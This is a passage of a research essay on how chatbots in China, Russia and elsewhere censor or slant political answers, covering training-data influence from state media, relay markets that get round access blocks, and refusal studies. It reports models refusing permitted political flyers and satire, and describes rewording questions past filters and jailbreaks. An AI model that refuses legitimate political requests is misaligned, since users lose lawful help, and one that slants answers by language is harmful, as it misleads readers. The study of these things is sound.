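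The two sets of arguments apply to different kinds of facts. If search engines already restrict results for a name to approved sources, a chatbot that reveals censored information one time in ten is an improvement for users. Users lose most when they are looking for something obscure that no censor has listed, such as a villager's blog post about a polluted river. A search engine might have shown the post on the second page of results, but a chatbot will probably leave it out.

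### Experiments on learning from chatbots and from search

Several experiments have compared what people learn about politics from chatbots and search engines, but in countries where neither is censored. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized trials with 2,858 people in Britain. Participants rated true and false statements about political issues, researched some of the issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, then rated the statements again. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes the same work, adds that this held for all four issues, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be persuasive.

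Chinese chatbots may do more harm than that last result seems to suggest, because they may leave facts out rather than just argue for one side while getting the facts right.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people in the United States to use ChatGPT, use Google or get no help before answering questions on crime rates and vaccine safety. The ChatGPT group learned more than the group with no help. It learned about as much as the Google group but understood the material better.

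Chatbots may help most by reducing C, the effort of finding out, in the condition for searching, pB > C. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that could consult the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot improved voters' answers to detailed questions and reduced their overconfidence. It also made information seem easier to get for less informed voters. However, the study compared the chatbot with a voter guide rather than a search engine, and the chatbot had a reliable official source to read, whereas the problem in China is that official sources are unreliable.

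Users' own reports of learning are less reliable. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a voting-advice chatbot generally said they had learned something. But daily chatbot users had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a larger gain as people who rarely or never used chatbots, so some of the reported learning may just reflect enthusiasm for the tool.

A more critical study, Jaidka and Furniturewala's *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, concludes that searching through a chatbot brings up less relevant news and can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

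Together, the British and American trials make it unlikely that the chat format by itself leaves people less informed. If people in China learn less from Doubao than they did from Baidu, the company's changes to the answers are the more likely cause. The trials don't show whether this happens, because the participants weren't looking for information that either tool was set up to withhold.

#### The missing experiment

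None of these trials had the same people look for the same censored facts through a Chinese search engine and a Chinese chatbot. *Search or Chat?* (2026) provides a basic design. It randomly assigned English speakers to a search engine or a chatbot and compared how they learned about debated topics. In a Chinese version, each participant would research some facts on Baidu and others on Doubao. A few of the facts would be uncensored but similarly difficult, to separate the effect of censorship from the effect of the tool.

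The experiment would have to record who found each fact, whether people believed what they found, whether they noticed that something was missing, and whether they kept looking. The last two matter most for judging the effect of reframing.

Such a study would be hard to carry out ethically, because researchers would be asking mainland participants to type forbidden questions into accounts linked to their phone numbers. Using milder subjects, such as a local food scandal that censors played down but didn't ban, would reduce the danger but reveal less about the most heavily censored facts. Researchers could also use their own accounts, which would show what the tools can reveal but not how long an ordinary person would keep trying.

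### Three tries at one question

A made-up example shows how much depends on the type of filter. Suppose a model mentions a certain censored fact in 40 percent of its answers, and an output filter misses half of those. Each question then has a 20 percent chance of bringing out the fact. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success in three tries is

1 − (1 − 0.20)³ = 1 − 0.512 = 0.488, or about 49 percent.

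Now suppose the company adds an input filter that blocks the question every time. The chance of getting the fact then falls to zero, however many times the user repeats the question. A search engine that shows only approved sources has the same effect if none of them reports the fact. If the user rewords the question and it gets past the input filter, only the unreliable output filter is left, and the chance over three tries is again 49 percent.

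The 49 percent figure overstates the user's chances, because a model that leaves a fact out once tends to leave it out again. Most people also won't ask three times. If nine users in ten ask once and the tenth asks three times, about 23 percent of them see the fact (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 49), only slightly more than the 20 percent who would see it if everyone asked once. For ordinary users, the chance of seeing the fact on the first attempt therefore matters much more than the chance after repeated attempts.

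The number of people who ask also matters. Suppose Baidu covers a scandal patchily, and of the hundred people who know the right words to search for, half find the story. Now suppose 300 people, including those hundred, each ask a chatbot one vague question about it, with a 20 percent chance of learning of the scandal. Sixty people would then find out instead of 50. By that count the chatbot makes the scandal more discoverable, but only 20 of the hundred determined searchers find it, down from 50, and the other 40 people have only a passing interest. A government worried about activists might prefer that result, while one worried about broad public opinion might not.

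### Foreign chatbots

People who get nowhere with a Chinese chatbot may also have trouble using a foreign one, because both the Chinese government and foreign AI companies restrict access. In 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China punished several website operators for providing access to ChatGPT without its approval. Tech Edition reported at the time that OpenAI was also blocking users in the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau. Anthropic doesn't officially support users in mainland China either. Whatever the companies' reasons, their restrictions help China's censors at no cost to the state, because people who get past the Great Firewall may still be unable to use the chatbots.

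A gray market has developed to get around both barriers. Relay services buy access to foreign models and resell it, forwarding customers' questions so that the provider doesn't see who is asking. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* cites research published in May 2026 by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found these services operating openly on Telegram, the shopping site Taobao and the code-sharing site GitHub. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, some charge as little as a tenth of the normal price for Anthropic's Claude.

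In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers that relay services could leak their data or send it abroad illegally. The excerpts of the warning in the South China Morning Post's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) concern security and privacy, not what foreign models say about Chinese politics. The TechRadar article describes a wider crackdown on Western models, but relays were still operating in September. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026), published that month, gives their number as 80,000 in the headline and "over 10,800" in the summary.

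Relays mainly serve developers who want a better model for writing code and may have little interest in politics. But the same model will also answer a question about June 1989. Anyone who uses a relay for work can therefore reach an uncensored source without further expense or effort, as can people who buy an "airport" subscription to watch Netflix.

The relay's operator can read every question and answer and could filter the political ones, as some airports block political sites. Customers also have to trust that they are getting the model they paid for, since the operator could quietly substitute a cheaper Chinese one.

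Using a VPN to reach a foreign chatbot directly may be getting riskier. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), leaked documents describe a Great Firewall that has become much better at recognizing common circumvention tools and can tell which VPN a person is using.

Most people don't seem to be looking for a foreign chatbot. In a CNNIC survey reported by China Daily, more than 90 percent of users said a domestic model was their first choice. Some may have been reluctant to tell an official survey that they preferred a banned product. But the result is plausible, since domestic chatbots are free or cheap and don't require a VPN.

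## State media in the training data of foreign models

Even people who reach a foreign chatbot don't entirely escape Chinese information control. Foreign companies train their models on the open web, where the Chinese state wrote or approved much of the Chinese-language text about politics. The Great Firewall can only keep foreign pages from readers in China, but a government can change what a foreign model learns by publishing its own text and deleting other people's.

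Suppose the web has 1,000 independent pages about a Party congress and 100 official ones. If a model is trained on all of them, 9 percent of its training pages on the subject are official. If the government publishes another 100 pages, the share rises to 17 percent. Deleting half the independent pages instead would have the same effect. The government can delete only pages on servers it controls, but those servers hold a great deal of the Chinese-language text on the web.

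The main evidence that state media in training data matters comes from six studies reported in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The team includes Margaret Roberts, who described fear, friction and flooding, and Eddie Yang, who proposed the digital dictator's dilemma.

### Official text in a public dataset

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so the researchers began with CulturaX, a public training dataset of web pages. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language pages with two collections of official text. One contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and the other about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

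A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among pages that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. The rate for pages about soccer or the weather was close to the average. Waight and colleagues point out that there were 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. The ratio falls to about 12 in a fairer comparison that also counts copies of Wikipedia text on other sites.

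Only 12 percent of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other sites, including those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. A developer that removed every known official site from its training data would therefore keep most of the official text.

The researchers then tested whether commercial models had memorized any of this text. They took 1,000 20-word phrases typical of the official articles, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced the rest almost word for word. The models did so for between 3 and nearly 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The researchers estimated that the official phrases were harder to predict than the others, which makes it less likely that the models were simply guessing the endings of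 repetitive official prose. The test is good evidence that the models were trained on official text, but it doesn't show that the text affected the views expressed in their answers.

### Training a model on official news

Only one of the six studies changed a model's training data and measured the result. The researchers used Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model from Meta whose training data included very little Chinese. They trained copies of it on up to 64,000 extra Chinese documents. One copy was trained on government-scripted news articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on ordinary web pages. The researchers then gave all the copies the same English-language training in how to answer questions. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each copy's answers to 144 questions about China were more favorable to the government than the original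 model's.

Training on just 6,400 scripted articles made the model's answers in Chinese more favorable almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the model more favorable, but less so. After training each copy on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked the copies and the original model whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages answered that it is. The copy trained on unscripted news answered that it is not and called the political system a hybrid, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

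Because the copies differed only in their training text, this experiment shows that official text can change a model's answers. It probably exaggerates the effect on commercial models, for three reasons. The extra documents came late in training, when text tends to have more influence. Each copy's extra training used only one kind of text, whereas official text makes up less than 2 percent of the Chinese pages in CulturaX. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text that might have outweighed the articles. The experiment tested only the effect of adding official text, and none of the six studies isolated the effect of deleting critical text.

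The slant also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and Korean, which share fewer characters with the training text. English answers changed too, but less. If commercial models learned from official text in the same way, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which language each answer came from. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favorable to China 75 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose it 53 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

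An AI model judged the Chinese answer more favorable 69 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

This is also an experiment, but it varies the language of the question. It shows that language affects the answer, but not why. Patriotic posts by ordinary people on Chinese-language websites could also contribute, and post-training may have taught the models to adapt to the views they associate with a language. The method also ranks two answers without measuring the size of the difference between them. The more favorable answer can still be critical, so Claude Opus's score of 88 percent doesn't mean that it praised the Chinese government in 88 percent of its answers.

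The last study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. The government of such a country has an unusually large influence on what people publish in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favorable than those in English. In the freest countries, answers in the local language were about as favorable as those in English or slightly less so.

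This result is correlational. The researchers also asked about the United States and China, which ruled out the possibility that some languages produce more favorable answers about every country. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in more than press freedom. For example, their critics may live in exile and write in English, which would leave less criticism in the local language even if the government published nothing.

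The commercial models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies with models available in 2026 and reported the results on a companion website. Every model still answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers in the local language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

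The newer models also completed official phrases much more often than the older ones. *Memorization Evidence*, the part of the website that covers this test, notes that the increase fits earlier research showing that larger models memorize more. The increase may therefore reflect the models' greater capacity more than any growth in official text.

### A faster route through search

Official text can also reach a foreign chatbot through web search, which takes days, while training a new model takes months. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test of 11 chatbots, all but one from outside China. The testers asked about ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of their Mandarin answers and 24 percent of their English answers.

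When the testers asked in Mandarin, the chatbot of the French company Mistral answered that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, and cited China's state news agency, Xinhua. When they asked in English, it found no credible evidence of such a petition.

The figures for individual chatbots are less reliable, because each gave only 20 answers per language. Meta's figure rose from 10 percent (two answers) in English to 25 percent (five answers) in Mandarin. Three of the chatbots did worse in English. Small tests may also exaggerate the problem. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used a larger, automated test of Russian propaganda and found much lower rates than earlier small studies had suggested.

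Chatbots may still be an improvement on search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

### When models refuse to criticize

American models also withhold political help for reasons that seem to have little to do with propaganda. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek. It asked each model to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

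According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the models refused an average of 34 percent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the freer places. Leaving out DeepSeek's two models hardly changes the averages, which become about 34 and 16 percent, but refusal rates varied greatly between models.

| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive countries |
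|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Official text in the training data probably does not explain most of this. The Board asked its questions in English, where the effect of Chinese text should be weak, and Cambodia's state media can hardly have shaped the English-language web. A model influenced by official propaganda should also praise the government. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer criticizing Xi Jinping, but whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support a restrictive government, it answered no, nearly always citing human rights.

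Caution about local law and users' safety fits the results better. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer about the king of Thailand because of the country's laws against insulting the monarch. When models advised against protesting, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk for restrictive countries, compared with 12 percent for freer ones. Most models were also more willing to write a poem than a flyer, which people could use to organize a protest. Chinese models refuse requests for help with organizing especially often, but pressure from Chinese regulators would not explain refusals by American companies' models.

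The Board says it can't determine the cause and warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to its behavior. Local law doesn't fully explain the refusals either. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, where people can freely criticize the government, but 7.5 percent of those about the other four freer places. It may have been avoiding disputed subjects as well as dangerous ones.

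The Board's requests came from an Australian internet address. Australians may legally protest against the Chinese government, but a model that applies Chinese law to them makes it harder to produce a flyer. China doesn't have to pay for this or request it. Developers could fix the problem by changing what they teach models to refuse, without removing any official articles from the training data.

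### What the state pays and what it controls

Official text can influence foreign models at almost no extra cost to the state, which already pays for the text to reach readers at home. Foreign developers pay to collect it and train on it. State media also seldom charge readers, whereas many independent newspapers have put their articles behind paywalls, and the *New York Times* is suing AI companies for using its work without payment. These newspapers have good commercial reasons, but their actions leave less independent text freely available for training.

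Producing more official text would be cheap too. Generating another 3.1 million pages, the number of official pages found in CulturaX, would cost about $6,800 at 1,000 tokens per page and the $2.19 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged in early 2025. Getting the new pages into training data would be much harder, since developers remove duplicates and low-quality text.

The state has little control over how its articles affect foreign models. Within days of the police beatings in Jiangyou, Baidu's chatbot had a prepared denial. An official article about the same event affects a foreign model only if the developer collects the article, keeps it and trains a new model on it. The Chinese government can't make that model refuse a question, and it can't correct an answer it dislikes or find out who asked.

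Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently and uses a language in which little else is written. Descriptions of China's political system meet the first two conditions well. Coverage of a protest in one city doesn't, because the government would usually prefer that nobody write about the protest, and it would have to publicize it to supply models with an official version.

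The audience also differs from the one domestic censorship targets. Most people in mainland China don't use foreign chatbots, so the slant mainly affects Chinese speakers elsewhere, including in Taiwan, who can also read a free press.

### By-product or strategy

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on models so far has been "indirect and unintentional". *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) likewise notes that neither their work nor the Oversight Board's shows deliberate manipulation by Beijing. The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022, and the government wrote most of them before it had a reason to consider chatbots.

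Now that researchers have shown the effect, governments have a reason to seek it. In the NewsGuard test, Microsoft's Copilot cited an article from AmigoNews.net to support the false petition story. A French government agency had identified that site as one of 13 fake news sites run by employees of Chinese state media. Chatbots can find these sites even if they are meant for human readers.

### What developers can do about it

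Developers could reduce the slant in post-training, or have a model translate each question into English before answering it. Waight and colleagues accept that either method might remove the difference between languages, but argue that this would hide a symptom of the influence without removing its cause. That seems too pessimistic if the English answer draws on a wider range of sources, because the user would then get a better answer. So far, though, the difference has persisted through two years of new models.

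Filtering is harder because official wording has spread widely. Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters disinformation sources from its training data and blocks untrustworthy sites in search. Its chatbot still repeated false claims in 38 percent of answers across the two languages, one of the worst results in the test.

A company also has to pay for this work separately in each language. Chinese has enough speakers to justify the expense, but a company has less to gain from checking its model's answers in Turkmen or Tajik, which have less independent text and fewer customers.

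### Compared with approved chatbots

Users still get far more information from foreign models than from those Chinese regulators approve. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, R1's answer was more favorable to China on 99 percent of the questions, in both Chinese and English. In another NewsGuard test, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53 percent of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026).

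A student in Beijing who gets past the Great Firewall and asks ChatGPT about June 1989 will probably learn what happened, even if the answer in Chinese is gentler on the government than the one in English. For a student in Taipei, who can read about it freely in Chinese, the same Chinese answer could be worse than the sources it replaces.

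## Russia and states that adapt foreign models

China has leading AI companies and a firewall that keeps out most of their foreign rivals. Few other countries have either. Two large Russian companies have their own chatbots, but Russia's internet has been more open than China's. In India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, companies and a university have adapted Chinese models instead.

### Yandex and Sber

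Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine and a voice assistant called Alice. Alice had an estimated 66 million monthly users in early 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *‘Alice,’ Russia’s AI, says ‘better keep quiet’ on Putin, political questions*. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024, which the Lithuanian organization Res Publica considers the end of Yandex's independence. Yandex's main chatbot competitor is GigaChat, from the state-owned bank Sber.

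Published accounts of these chatbots describe pressure from owners, from officials' complaints and from media laws, under which the authorities label critical outlets "foreign agents" or ban them as "undesirable organizations". The accounts don't describe an approval test like China's.

Yandex's search engine already favored the Russian government's side of the war in Ukraine. Res Publica cites a 2022 study that found it more likely than Google or Bing to return false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. This bias also affects YandexGPT, the company's language model, because it has often answered political questions by sending people to Yandex search.

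### Prepared refusals

In January 2025, journalists from the Russian outlet Holod asked YandexGPT who started the war in Ukraine and how the opposition leader Alexei Navalny died. Both times it replied that many websites had information on the topic and suggested a search. Meduza's *Certain topics are temporarily restricted* (2025) extended the test to GigaChat, which repeated the same few sentences, saying that language models have no opinions and that some topics are "temporarily restricted". Meduza calls the experiment unscientific, but identical wording in answers to different questions is good evidence that the text was prepared in advance.

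GigaChat's filter was crude. It blocked a direct question about Tiananmen Square in 1989, but when the journalists asked about a photograph of a man in front of tanks, the chatbot answered that the army had killed civilians, though it refused to say how many. It also refused to discuss Xi Jinping's resemblance to Winnie the Pooh, a topic that has little to do with Russia.

After a second question about Navalny, GigaChat returned a message telling the journalists to try again in an hour. At another point it prompted them to log in with a Sber account. The wait slows repeated questioning, and the login links the questions to a customer of a state bank.

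Such refusals are common enough that *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a benchmark for Russian-speaking models, has graders check whether a "censor" has replaced the answer with a standard text.

The controls also failed at times. In August 2025, a pro-war blogger asked GigaChat for objective, independent media, and it listed several outlets that the authorities had banned or labeled foreign agents. According to Meduza's *Commitment to providing facts without bias* (2025), the news site The Bell got similar recommendations and published them, but a day later it found that GigaChat was recommending the state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti instead. Sber probably changed a filter, an instruction or a list of sources, since retraining and testing a large model usually takes longer than a day.

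Some of the original recommendations came with links to Ruwiki, an edited copy of Wikipedia that the authorities hope will replace it. Ruwiki's censorship evidently wasn't enough to keep banned outlets out of the answers. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Party line editing* (2024) reports that Ruwiki lacked about 110 of Wikipedia's articles on the war and that its editors had changed 205,000 characters in articles about freedom of speech.

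### An audit of 2,371 political figures

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of Russian chatbots with others. It covers 156,486 answers from 14 models to requests of the form "Tell me about [name]", using the names of 2,371 political figures. Each model was asked in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported. Another model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia page and marked it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal. About 3.3 percent of the answers were refusals.

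YandexGPT and GigaChat refused to answer especially often in Russian, and more often when asked about people born in Russia than about anyone else. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which a policy aimed at a Russian audience doesn't explain.

Noels and colleagues sorted refusals into three kinds: error messages, canned refusals that recur word for word, and generated refusals, which include all others. They take the first two as signs of a separate filter and the third as a sign of training. Only GigaChat and YandexGPT regularly gave canned refusals. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the American president's son, YandexGPT advised searching the web, the same advice Holod had received about Navalny.

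YandexGPT also produced many generated refusals, as did Alibaba's Qwen and the French model Mistral. These are harder to interpret, because a reply that the model has no information about a minor politician may simply be true.

A model may refuse questions about people from its own country without being under state control. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. The stronger evidence of state control over the Russian models is that they give prepared replies when asked in Russian about Russian politicians.

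The audit also checked for omissions, defined as points that a model left out but at least 80 percent of the models mentioned. YandexGPT omitted more than most models, but so did Claude, and both wrote shorter answers than average. Most of the 14 models were Western, so the test partly measures disagreement with Western models.

### From silence to the official account

In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Russian president's Human Rights Council, complained that Yandex's assistant Alice and a rival assistant refused to say whom the Donbas region belonged to or what had happened in Bucha, where Russian troops killed Ukrainian civilians in 2022. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) quotes him praising ChatGPT for at least giving both sides.

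By January 2026, Alice was answering questions about the war when asked in Russian. Policy Genome, a project founded by Ihor Samokhodskyi, asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian claims about the war in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and had two people score the 126 answers. Alice answered all seven questions in Russian, and six of those answers endorsed the Kremlin's position, including one that said the Bucha massacre was staged. It refused six of the seven questions in English.

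Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that when Policy Genome asked Alice about Bucha in English, it first gave a correct answer and then replaced it with a statement that it couldn't respond. The correct answer therefore came from either the model's training or a web search, and a filter then removed it, as happens in several Chinese services.

Alice went from silence on Bucha in 2024 to denial in 2026, which resembles the shift from refusal to reframing in Alibaba's models. Fadeyev's complaint may have contributed, or Yandex may have become more confident in what its model would say. Alice's score is based on only seven questions, so one different answer would move it by 14 percentage points. Samokhodskyi says in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that the method doesn't prove intent or establish causes.

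Sber seems to keep most of its political controls outside the model. *GigaChat Family* (2025), the company's technical paper, mentions a "censorship filter" in the service for programmers, and Sber has released open-weight versions. *Iva's Shortform* reports a test of one of these, GigaChat 3, with 21 questions on subjects sensitive in Russia. In Russian, the model refused three questions and gave pro-Russian answers to three. Asked 21 similar questions about China, a Qwen model gave 19 answers that favored the Communist Party. This was a very quick check in which Claude wrote the questions and helped analyze the answers, but the gap is large.

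If the result holds, Russian censorship will spread less through downloads than Chinese censorship does, because Sber's filter stays on its own servers.

### India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates

*Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville and colleagues at China Media Project, argues that some countries use free Chinese models to advance their own control of information. Its examples come from an electoral democracy, a Malaysian company that sells a religious product, and a university in an absolute monarchy. The evidence differs for each.

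In February 2025, China Media Project published a test of chatbots from two Indian companies, only one of which failed to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Krutrim, part of the ride-hailing group Ola, offered a version of DeepSeek-R1 that answered questions about Chinese politics in detail but gave no answer even when asked who Modi was. Yotta's chatbot, myShakti, listed criticisms of Modi in full, including his "authoritarian" style. The report, which draws on this test, says that models Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Modi's democratic record, but that description fits only Krutrim.

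Krutrim's refusals don't seem to have depended on DeepSeek. *Everyone’s asking DeepSeek tough questions. Spare a thought for Indian Krutrim AI* (Bose, 2025) describes a January 2025 test of the company's earlier chatbot. The chatbot gave the same canned reply to questions about press freedom under Modi and past criminal charges against his home minister. When Bose asked why Ola's electric scooters were catching fire, it recommended the company's websites.

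In March 2024 the Indian government told AI companies to make sure their systems didn't show bias or threaten the electoral process, then exempted startups after the industry protested. That pressure could explain why Krutrim was more cautious than Yotta. But CDO Magazine reported that Krutrim also avoided questions about the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, and China Media Project found that another Krutrim model answered critically when asked about press freedom. Krutrim therefore seems more likely to have been avoiding trouble of every kind than carrying out a government censorship policy.

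In Malaysia, Zetrix, a company that runs online government services, built the chatbot NurAI on a DeepSeek model with help from DeepSeek's staff. Zetrix advertises it as the first language model to follow Islamic law, and the deputy prime minister praised it at its launch in August 2025. When Colville and colleagues asked how a gay or transgender person could protect their rights, NurAI recommended repentance. That answer is consistent with Zetrix's description of the chatbot, and people who choose an Islamic chatbot presumably expect religious advice. A conservative answer isn't in itself evidence of state censorship.

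NurAI's answers about China are more surprising. In Malay, it refused to recommend programs for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, although Malaysians have protested on their behalf. A stray apostrophe in an English question about Taiwan changed its answer from a balanced one to the Chinese government's position. Its answer about who owns an area that China, Malaysia and Indonesia all claim depended on the language of the question. No Malaysian government would want that, so these answers probably came from DeepSeek's model.

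The example from the United Arab Emirates is K2-Think, which a university there built on a Qwen model. Colville and colleagues write that it refused to discuss abuses in prisons the country ran in Yemen, but also that it gave the facts in English and, in Arabic, called them unreliable. The second description is more precise and suggests reframing for a domestic audience. However, the example covers only one subject, and they don't report asking the original Qwen model the same question. The Arabic answer could come from the university's training, from Qwen or from Arabic text on the web. K2-Think is available for download, so other researchers could check.

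Japan is a useful comparison because its government has no wish to spread Chinese propaganda. The Japanese company Abeja also used public money to build a model on Qwen, and in one answer about Xinjiang the model wrote that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official Chinese framing.

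### The price of entry

A government that wants a compliant chatbot can get one most cheaply by having a company add a filter to an existing model. Retraining the model costs more, and building one from scratch costs far more. Ball and Hackemann compare what each stage of control requires.

| | Filtering data before training | Post-training | Filters and instructions in the running service |
|---|---|---|---|
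| Access needed | The whole training process | The model's parameters | The running service |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of control | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

A government that starts from someone else's finished model can't filter the data it learned from.

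Neither Sber nor Krutrim appears to have published the cost of its political controls. The available figures cover AI development instead. India's national AI program has a budget of nearly $1.21 billion, according to DW, and Abeja received about $647,000 from the Japanese government to develop new models.

Political controls seem to take little work to add to a model. Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 censored answers to make a small Qwen model censor questions about Taiwan. At that rate, censoring 100 subjects would take 3,000 answers. If each took ten minutes to write, one person would need 500 hours, or about three months of work. Testing for overblocking would take more time.

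Running a popular chatbot costs much more. If each of the 66 million people in Alice's estimated audience asked 50 questions a month and got 500-token answers, those answers would cost about $3.6 million a month, or $43 million a year, at DeepSeek's early 2025 price of $2.19 per million tokens. The company would pay this whether or not it censored anything, so political control adds little to the bill.

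No comparable figure has been published for the cost of a national firewall. Even for China, the available figures cover either one laboratory's contracts or government spending on all censorship. A chatbot filter is almost certainly cheaper, because it runs on one company's servers while a firewall needs equipment throughout a country's networks. However, the filter controls only the answers of that company's chatbot.

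Developers who adapt a foreign model may also have to pay to remove the original developer's politics. Krutrim changed DeepSeek's answers about the border between India and China to say that both countries claim the disputed areas. Yotta apparently left DeepSeek's answers unchanged, and its chatbot, myShakti, sometimes assigned one of those areas to China. A government that wants its own censorship in a Chinese model has to pay to remove China's censorship as well as to add its own.

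Entering the market cheaply also doesn't guarantee a lasting product. Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal’s AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline* reports that Krutrim's newer assistant, Kruti, was unavailable in 2026.

### Do alignment methods help censors?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann argue that its methods serve the intentions of whoever is in charge. The technique that stops a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre. They count a restriction as misuse only if it violates internationally recognized human rights or serves a few powerful actors at users' expense.

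The paper's main example is China, where the regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 questions for the model to refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. It also discusses xAI's chatbot Grok, whose owner, Elon Musk, had it changed to suit his political views, apparently by rewriting its standing instructions. Instructions are the cheapest form of control, but they can have unintended effects. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led Grok to praise Hitler.

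One objection Ball and Hackemann consider is that alignment research should stop, because adults can decide for themselves what to read, and because jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's restrictions) work like VPNs for people under censorship. They reply that models without safeguards would help criminals and endanger vulnerable users, and that the risks will grow as AI systems act more independently.

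Ball and Hackemann argue that legal protection depends on the rule of law and the ability to enforce it, and that American law may even protect a company that slants its own model. This is their answer to the possible objection that the danger is exaggerated because governments can ban foreign models and courts in democracies protect free speech. Besides competition between models, they recommend more transparency, independent tests and public education.

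The Russian and Indian cases suggest that censors don't need much alignment research. A list of names and a prepared sentence can produce refusals like those of GigaChat and Krutrim, and websites used keyword lists long before chatbots existed. Research could help censors more by fixing the weaknesses of these methods, such as answers that change when the user rephrases a question. Censors would especially benefit from safeguards that survive retraining, which would stop people from removing the censorship from a downloaded model.

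The same methods can also work against a censor. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filtered Russian-language web pages by topic before training because they judged that Russian law had suppressed competing views. This is technically the same kind of filtering that China requires, but the developers published what they did and why, so others can object. Their openness supports Ball and Hackemann's case for transparency.

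### When people can ask elsewhere

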